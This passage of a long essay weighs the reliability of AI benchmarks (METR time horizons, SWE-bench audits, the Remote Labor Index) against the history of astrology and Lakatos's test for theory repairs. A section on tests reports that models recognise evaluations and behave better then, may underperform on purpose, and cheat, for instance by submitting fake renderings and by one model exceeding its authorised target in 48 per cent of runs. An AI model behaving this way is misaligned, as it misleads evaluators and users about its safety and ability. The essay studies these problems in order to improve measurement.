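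METR also found that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but this evidence is much weaker and gives little reason to think the gap is widening. The standard error is 5.5 points, and when only models that were the best available at their release are compared, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow.

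In METR's study, each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer's comments, so the results do not show that models are incapable of passing review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. It objects to the inference that a model that scores 60 per cent can resolve 60 per cent of real issues. That inference would be unsafe even if SWE-bench Verified had no flawed tests and no contamination. METR does not say that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

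### Timing programmers with and without AI

Even a patch that a maintainer would merge may not save time, since somebody has to write the prompt and check the result. METR had measured time directly in an earlier trial, which METR (2026) summarises along with a follow-up. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

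The leading models of that time could resolve between 40 and 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified without help. A manager who used those scores to forecast time saved would have been wrong about these developers, who took longer when they used AI. The developers had detailed knowledge of their projects that the models lacked, so the result may not hold for a newcomer to a codebase.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included slowdowns of up to 9 per cent.

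METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those it surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

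Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10 per cent of the time on eight of them and 80 per cent on the other two, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.2, a saving of 24 per cent. If she keeps those two tasks out of the trial, it will show a saving of only 10 per cent. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves for this reason. Developers' own reports don't resolve this, because METR found in the first trial that such estimates can be quite unreliable. The client who excused astrologers' misses made the opposite error by leaving failures out of the count.

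Timing tasks was also a problem, because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, and could no longer say how long a single task had taken.

One solution is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But comparing two models cannot show how much time either saves over working by hand, and one task is a small sample of research.

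### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, comes closer to paid work by giving AI agents freelance projects that professionals had already completed. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later round of results, describes the design. The 240 projects come from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must return finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

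In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work for six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. A later system reached 4.17 per cent, or ten projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent in July 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent, which would be about 99 of the full 240 projects. The first result was a poor guide to what AI could do about a year later.

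Better models were only part of the reason. By July the agents worked in a loop with a second agent, which played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while its competitors had $50. These changes help show what a buyer could get from a complete system, but they make it harder to tell how much the underlying model had improved.

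High scores on other benchmarks did not guarantee success on the index. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. In Anthropic's November results, the same model completed about 21 per cent of the freelance projects. Both scores can be right, because solving a mathematics problem and producing building plans that a client would pay for are different abilities, and a score on the first is weak evidence about the second.

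The Center for AI Safety also tested whether AI judges could replace expensive human judges. It calibrated the AI judges on older models and then applied them to newer ones. The judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, though they ranked the models in roughly the right order. Their scores could have been some help to a buyer choosing between two models, but would have seriously misled one deciding how many freelancers to replace.

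Work inside an organisation can be harder still to imitate, because so much of it depends on unwritten context. Epoch AI, a research group, built a set of tests from its own routine tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Those six included the two named in the title, which were at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. A model that earns two-thirds of the marks may still be useful, if an employee can finish its work in less time than it would take to start from nothing.

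Hong and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how people build benchmarks. Designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, with no comparison to human workers, and they favour tasks that are easy to mark. Developers sometimes train models towards a benchmark, as a school might drill pupils for an entrance examination.

### Time horizons and their errors

METR's best-known measure is meant to express capability in units that a manager can understand. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and when it succeeds it is often several times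 faster than the person.

To find the horizon, METR first pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, and then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. With b = 1 and a horizon of four hours, the model has an 80 per cent chance on one-hour tasks and a 20 per cent chance on sixteen-hour tasks. If a company needs work to be right four times out of five, it should plan around the one-hour figure.

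GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had a 50 per cent chance overall of completing tasks of roughly that length. But it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks are in each group can get much more reliable work from a model than its horizon implies.

The growth in horizons has been easier to establish than their level. METR's early data gave a doubling time of 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or growth of about 3.6 times a year, and METR (2026) got the same figure after switching to an expanded set of tasks for the newer models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

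*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. Their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had also left out people who tried a task and failed. Counting them makes the tasks look harder and raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

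Equal multiples of human time do not represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. 新智元 reported that the rule that longer human tasks are harder for AI did not hold on the Remote Labor Index.

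Forecasts based on these horizons have been wrong in both directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made early in 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecast raised this to 24 in case progress was speeding up. Within weeks, a new model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the long-run trend was probably too low.

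Companies' records of their own work suggest the opposite error, that benchmark scores overstate what AI agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its agents perform on research work inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they completed 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to calculate horizons at 80 per cent reliability, meaning the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times higher than Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes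 for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

A 16-minute horizon is consistent with a success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A curve with b at about 0.6 passes close to both figures. On such a curve, a model completes nearly half of its three-hour tasks but still fails one in five 15-minute tasks. The first figure matters more to a company that can easily check the results, and the second matters more if nobody is going to check them.

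Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. He compared the internal figures with METR horizons estimated from each model's position on Epoch's general index, not with horizons METR had measured, and the conversion adds another source of error. METR's human times also come from people new to the task. It warns that an employee who knows the project would be faster, so the same work counts as longer in METR's tests than it would inside a company. These differences could account for part of the gap, but they would have to be very large to account for a factor of 33, and the 2.3-fold error in ErnestScribbler's calculation is much too small to do so.

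Benchmark scores still carry information. In METR's merge study, later models generally had both higher scores and higher acceptance rates, and the AI judges on the Remote Labor Index ranked models in roughly the right order. An AI score is a legitimate sign of ability by Gassendi's standard for a conjecture, which he thought horoscopes failed to meet.

### Why stronger models are harder to measure

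METR can locate a model's 50 per cent point only if the model fails a reasonable number of tasks. Once it succeeds at almost all of them, there are too few failures to fit the curve and the horizon becomes an extrapolation. This was already happening early in 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and even the expanded set was nearly too easy. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

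Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but people have to attempt them first to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Most of the human times in METR's November update were estimates, as Faisal notes, so the time horizons of the strongest models depend heavily on judgements about how long a person would have taken.

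Long tasks are also hard to mark. A program can check whether code runs correctly, but it can't easily check whether a research plan is worth following. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a program can do the marking. This may explain why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and coding, and it means they are likely to be strongest on the tasks that are easiest to score.

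METR added some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

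Such ratings are hard to turn into a trend. There are few tasks of this kind, expert markers can disagree, and "borderline above the bar" has no obvious equivalent in hours. Meanwhile, on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. The measurements are therefore more exact for work that models already do well than for the open-ended work that companies would need to hand over for AI to run research by itself.

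### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

AI evaluators can't assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Astrologers could assume this about the planets, though they had trouble measuring birth times and separating one influence from another. METR's report for the winter of 2025–26 describes AI systems as typically aware when someone is testing them, and as behaving better at those times.

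This damages predictive validity, and more testing does not repair it. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1 per cent of the runs it recognises as tests and in 10 per cent of all others. If it recognises nine tests in ten, evaluators will see shortcuts in about 1.9 per cent of runs. Thousands of extra runs will make that estimate more precise, but users will still see shortcuts in about 10 per cent of runs. Goad could hope that thirty years of weather records would average out his errors, but averaging works only if test conditions resemble those outside the test.

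Recognizing a test matters most when the test measures conduct, such as whether a model will deceive its user or exceed its permissions, because the model could then look safer than it is. Recognition can't help a model solve problems beyond its ability, but the model could hold back and look less capable than it is. METR warns that capable models may do this on evaluations of ability.

METR is considering several responses. It could build test environments realistic enough to pass for ordinary use, though it does not know whether this is feasible. Researchers could examine a model's internal activity or written reasoning for signs that it has identified a test. Companies could also record and investigate worrying behaviour in actual use. This would provide evidence from outside the test, much as the Breslau death registers did for Neumann.

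A model may also get a high score by cheating, which usually means satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task the rule is supposed to represent. In one 3D modelling project on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model file and inspecting the geometry. A year earlier, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI monitor that read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 had found many cases of cheating, though it also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

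METR now searches for cheating before it publishes a time horizon. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review those runs and decide whether to change their scores. Even if METR caught every case, it would still be unclear how to score them. Suppose a model passes 60 tasks out of 100 and cheats on 15 of them. Counting all 60 as successes overstates its ability, but counting only 45 may understate it, because the model might have solved some of the other 15 without cheating if the shortcut had not been available.

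The amount of cheating can also vary sharply between models, so an evaluator can't apply a fixed discount to every score. OpenAI tested whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But users can expect the same restraint only if GPT-6 Astra's behaviour didn't depend on recognising the test.

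## How AI developers respond when a benchmark fails

An AI developer that learns a benchmark is faulty can repair it, replace it, explain how to read its scores, or keep reporting them. Between 2024 and 2026, developers did all of these with SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. Much of the evidence of its faults came from OpenAI, which had promoted two versions of the test.

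### The repair of 2024

The early complaint was that SWE-bench made models look worse than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, a model had to make the function display a warning in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model was not given.

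OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. Developers objected to the tests in 61.1 per cent of the tasks and to the description in 38.3 per cent. Including tasks with other problems, OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent, and thought it had probably been too strict. In August 2024, OpenAI published 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, along with the developers' ratings.

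GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on Verified. Choosing easier tasks would also have raised the score, and Verified did contain a smaller share of long tasks. OpenAI therefore grouped tasks by how long the developers thought each fix would take, and compared scores within each group. If Verified had merely favoured easy tasks, those scores should have stayed the same. They rose, most clearly in the two easiest groups, which held most of the tasks. This is good evidence that the repair removed nearly impossible tasks.

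### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the test. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), dated 23 February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

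In 49 of these tasks, the tests required a detail that the description didn't specify. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests also covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library with a single change, and the benchmark describes one of the bugs but tests for all three. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

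All 82 tasks had passed three reviewers in 2024, so OpenAI's filter, which was meant to be strict, had been too lenient. A review for Epoch AI had also underestimated the problem. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve and judged 14 of them (35 per cent) invalid. From this they estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the whole benchmark was faulty, but the 82 tasks alone make up 16.4 per cent of it.

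The difference comes mostly from how the reviewers judged the hard tasks. If OpenAI's engineers had also rejected 35 per cent of their 138 tasks, they would have found about 48 faulty ones, just under 10 per cent of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had deliberately been strict, too. Careful reviewers evidently disagree about what makes a test unfair, and the figure of 82 is less certain than it looks.

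OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over fifteen turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or solutions from memory. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one human solution, including line numbers, when given only the task's identification code. OpenAI had given GPT-5 the answers, so it used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. The experiment shows that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI added that models were more likely to pass tasks they had been trained on, but it did not report how many points this added to their scores.

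### A ceiling that models broke through

If no system can legitimately pass the 82 faulty tasks and the other 418 are sound, the highest legitimate score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best score in February 2026 was just below that.

In April, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes a new model's tests, that the model had scored 93.9 per cent, or about 469 tasks on average. Even if it had solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. The result surprised people who followed the benchmark. One analyst in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had assumed that scores would level off well below 100 per cent and had doubted that 93.9 was possible.

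OpenAI had already seen something similar with GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these tasks came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting and the approximate version of Django that introduced it. It had apparently learned this from Django's release notes.

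Memorisation is the most likely explanation for that case, but there is another explanation for some of the others. A model that knows a project's habits may guess that a new function should be called `get_annotation`, as an experienced contributor might. This is a useful skill, but SWE-bench was never meant to test it. So 83.6 per cent is the maximum score only for a programmer who works from the description and never guesses a hidden requirement. A higher score is a reason to look for memorised answers, but it doesn't prove that a model used them.

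### Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them

OpenAI's February audit examined only tasks that a model had often failed. This was a good way to find tests that reject correct answers but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones, which seldom produce failures. Brand and Denain had also chosen unsolved tasks. The astrologers who questioned a birth time only after a failed forecast had selected their cases in the same way. Yu and colleagues examined successes instead and found that one in five passing patches was wrong.

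Tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak can together leave the average score looking reasonable while making it harder to tell models apart. For example, a benchmark of 100 tasks might have 70 sound tasks, 20 with tests so strict that only someone who knows the official solution can pass, and 10 with tests so weak that any attempt passes. In this example, model A can really fix 60 per cent of the bugs and model B 90 per cent.

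| | Model A | Model B | Model A, having memorised the 20 strict tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on 70 sound tasks | 42 | 63 | 42 |
| Passes on 20 strict tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Passes on 10 weak tasks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Score | 52 | 73 | 72 |

When the models have not memorised any answers, the faults shrink a real gap of 30 points to 21 but leave the models in the right order. Contamination nearly eliminates the gap because it turns the strict tasks into a test of memory. A buyer who saw scores of 72 and 73 would probably choose the cheaper model.

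### Less than five months of SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI said it had found some contamination in Pro too, but that the cases were rarer and milder, and that no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory.

The next day an outsider posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on LessWrong, with a 100-task audit that relied partly on Claude's analysis. The auditor had chosen the tasks at random, so the sample could reveal tests that were too strict as well as tests that were too weak, and many were too weak. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another project had confused "is not one of" with "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the mistaken tests,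 so a correct program failed.

People kept using SWE-Bench Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes running leading models on the benchmark for a public dashboard. Over eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent.

OpenAI then audited Pro as it had audited Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark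 was broken.

This audit did count weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' figure. Other tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test required two.

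The engineers' figures also imply a second ceiling, limiting an honest score to roughly 75.3 per cent. Leaving out the weak tests, about 24.7 per cent of the tasks had a fault that should make correct work fail. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, so it passed at least 36 tasks that even correct work should have failed. Some models may have copied the answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped Pro in mid-June because some models had found the correct solution in a project's stored history of changes.

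The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's audit to 8 July 2026. In the audit, OpenAI retracted the advice to use Pro that it had given less than five months earlier. This time it recommended no replacement, and it asked experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

Some people suspected OpenAI's motives. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese repost edited with AI, collects complaints that OpenAI rejected Pro just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook GPT-5.5 on it. In Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

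The faults were real, though the timing may have suited OpenAI. The LessWrong auditor had described them in February, and Artificial Analysis had acted three weeks before OpenAI did. A later commenter on the LessWrong post had checked the whole benchmark and judged 15 to 24 per cent of it unsolvable. The commenter reported this to Pro's maintainers but got no reply.

### Defending a score and continuing to report it

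Anthropic's system card acknowledged OpenAI's concerns about Verified but defended the improvement of its new model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the human solution and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. It then removed every problem on which any of the compared models looked suspicious, and recalculated the scores. At the reference setting, Anthropic removed 8 to 15 per cent of the problems in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Its lead on Verified, originally 13.1 points, was still at least 9.6.

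Anthropic published the results for the whole range of settings, from strict to lenient, so readers can see that the lead does not depend on a convenient choice of setting. This is a better defence than most astrologers offered, because an astrologer who gave Jupiter more weight after a failed forecast could choose whatever weight fitted the facts.

But Anthropic's defence supports Mythos Preview's lead over the older model more than it supports the score of 93.9. Anthropic conceded that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder problems. When the suspicious problems were put back into the test, the older models' pass rates fell, while the new model's stayed about the same. Anthropic also pointed to gains on its internal benchmarks, which nobody outside the company can check.

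Later announcements gave readers less information. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro with an asterisk about evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.7's with a similar warning in a footnote. ddxgz, in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, objects that readers could not compare Opus 4.7's 64.3 per cent with GPT-5.5's 58.6 because Anthropic had not said which problems it suspected. Anthropic said only that Opus 4.7 kept its lead over its predecessor without those problems, which did not help customers choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

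Epoch AI also still runs the older test. Its page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but repeats the estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks are faulty, well below what OpenAI found. Epoch has made cheating harder by blocking internet access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. In February 2026 it also upgraded the software that models use to work on the tasks, and their scores rose significantly. Anyone who compared a score from January with one from March without knowing this would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for an improvement in the model.

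Sigüenza called his own forecasts a waste of time. Developers who add labels and footnotes to benchmark scores are admitting less, which is arguably fairer, since the scores still contain some information. But people who quote a score rarely include the footnote. Ganhotra imagines a director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it, without knowing that OpenAI no longer endorses the test.

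### Training towards what is measured

A developer can raise a benchmark score without leaked answers by training a model on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* raises this concern about METR's time horizons. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, but METR had only 14 tasks of that length, so one more success would raise the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. The topics were public, and most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, so a company could easily have bought or generated practice material.

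AI companies had good commercial reasons to train models in those skills, and OpenAI had openly said it was doing so for its Codex models. The post does not accuse anyone of doing this to improve METR's chart. But METR was then measuring the work developers were trying hardest to improve, so a forecast for other kinds of work based on those results would probably be too high.

A METR employee who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks were among the main reasons people misread the measure. Another employee, speaking personally, rejected the post's suggestion that METR's choice of curve produces the exponential trend. The trend was still exponential with a different curve.

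Practice of this kind differs from memorising answers, because a model that has practised on thousands of bugs may have become better at fixing them. The rise on SWE-Bench Pro from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent could come from better models, practice on similar tasks and remembered or copied solutions. OpenAI's audit does not separate these causes, and a company deciding what work to give to a model would need to know how much each contributed.

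### Lakatos's test

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge repairs to a theory. He agreed with Kuhn that scientists seldom abandon a theory because of one failure. They protect its central claims, which he called the hard core, by changing the assumptions around them. Lakatos called such a change progressive if it predicted something new and observation then confirmed at least part of the prediction, and degenerating if it only explained away what had already gone wrong.

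When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling it, calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Astronomers could test both explanations by looking for the planet, whereas an astrologer who moved a client's birth time by twenty minutes to fit an accident had predicted nothing that anyone could check.

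By this standard, OpenAI's 2024 repair of SWE-bench was progressive. If the benchmark contained impossible tasks, scores should have risen within each difficulty band once OpenAI removed them, and they did. Anthropic carried out a similar check on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, after finding most of the questions and answers in its training data. It rewrote 100 items so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. A model that had only memorised the answers should have done worse on the new versions. Mythos Preview and two competitors scored higher on them than on the originals, so memorisation probably added little to their original scores. Anthropic could not produce enough equivalent variants for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, and left its score out of the system card.

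OpenAI switched to Pro expecting it to be a better measure, tested that prediction, and published the result when it failed. It had also publicised evidence against Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create and had used in its own announcements. These disclosures are the strongest point in the developers' favour. By contrast, when Gassendi outlived Morin's prediction of his death, Morin kept his faith in astrology, and Gassendi's side publicised the failure.

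There is also a good case for calling the series degenerating. Scale AI built Pro much as others had built Verified, by collecting changes and tests that programmers had written for their own projects, and Pro failed in much the same ways. In 2024, OpenAI had already described overly specific tests, vague instructions and probable contamination, so its later audits mostly found more of the same problems. Blaming one benchmark and moving to another of the same design protects the design, as blaming Stöffler protected astrology. In these audits, OpenAI withdrew its support for two benchmarks but did not retract any specific claim about what its models could do.

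The later audits are also harder to check than the repair. In 2024 OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings for every task they examined. Ganhotra points out that it released no such labels in 2026, so outsiders cannot see which 82 Verified tasks it rejected or recalculate old scores without them. He wants every leaderboard to include a record of its audits, hidden requirements and leak checks, plus a second score on any cleaner subset.

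How to judge the whole series depends on which claim counts as the hard core. If the hard core is that models are getting better at programming, the benchmarks are replaceable instruments, and the claim has other support. For example, the maintainers in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) saw better code from newer models. If the hard core is that a score on tests taken from GitHub shows how much of a programmer's work a model can do, the repairs since 2024 have done little to support it. OpenAI's 2026 audits explained why the scores were unreliable but did not produce corrected scores that anyone could compare with results at work.

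Lakatos set no deadline for this judgement, because a degenerating programme can recover. Without a deadline, his test is hard to apply to a line of benchmarks only three years old, and Goad could have asked for another thirty years of weather records. The test is easier to apply to a single repair, if the people making it say what they expect.

Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, suggests updating benchmarks like software, with small numbered releases that change only the faulty tasks. Evaluators would then need to rerun models only on those tasks. When Anthropic ran Mythos Preview with the corrections for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the model's score rose from 82 to 92.1 per cent. However, Anthropic also allowed roughly four times as long for each task, so the result does not show how much the corrections contributed.

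Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) changes how solutions are graded. Its instructions read like ordinary messages between colleagues, and an AI agent writes tests to suit each submitted solution, following recipes from human experts. If this works, the tests should accept a correct solution whatever its functions are called and still reject an incomplete one. Snorkel AI could check this by asking maintainers to review random samples of passing and failing solutions.

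## Whether a rival theory removed astrology's basis

Historians disagree about how much new science contributed to astrology's decline. Until about the 1970s, most accepted the popular account, in which astronomers discovered how the universe works and so removed astrology's basis. In that account, something new took the place of the old, as when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark instead. Historians have since found many problems with the account.

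### The older account

In Aristotle's universe, the changeable earth lay at the centre of unchanging heavens, where it received influences from above and sent none back. According to the older account, a series of discoveries discredited this picture, and astrology with it.

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published his argument that the earth is a planet and circles the sun. A bright new star appeared in 1572 and a comet in 1577. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe looked for their parallax, the apparent shift of a nearby object against the distant stars when the observer moves. The moon shifts by up to about a degree, and anything closer would shift by more. Tycho found no shift for the star and much less than a degree for the comet, so both had to be beyond the moon, where Aristotle had held that nothing new could appear. Around 1611 observers with telescopes saw spots on the sun. In 1687 Isaac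 Newton published his theory of gravitation, in which the same force pulls a stone to the ground and holds the moon in its orbit.

Pfeffer describes this explanation as a common refrain in the mid-twentieth century, and cites Thomas Kuhn's *The Copernican Revolution* (1957) as an example. However, in a passage from the book quoted in Patheos' *16th-17th Century Astronomers Loved Astrology (Part Two)*, Kuhn describes astronomy and astrology as one profession for 1,800 years, and says that Brahe and Kepler had patrons because people thought they cast the best horoscopes. This is a difficulty for the explanation, because some of the astronomers whose discoveries supposedly refuted astrology were still casting horoscopes.

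The older account still has adherents. In a philosophy thesis, Beko explains astrology's sudden loss of popularity in the seventeenth century by its conflict with the generally accepted view of the world. But a new theory can damage an older practice in several ways, and the account does not distinguish them:

- The theory can contradict the practice, by implying that its calculations or predictions are wrong.
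- It can remove the explanation of why the practice should work, and leave the procedures as they were.
- It can draw specialists to other problems, so that they neglect the practice without refuting it.

A rival theory could have undermined astrology in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence. If the theory contradicted astrology, the contradiction should appear in the charts or in arguments that the charts were wrong. If the decisive factor was that astrology lost its explanation, scholars should have accepted the new physics before they dropped astrology. If specialists simply moved on to other problems, they would have written very little about astrology.

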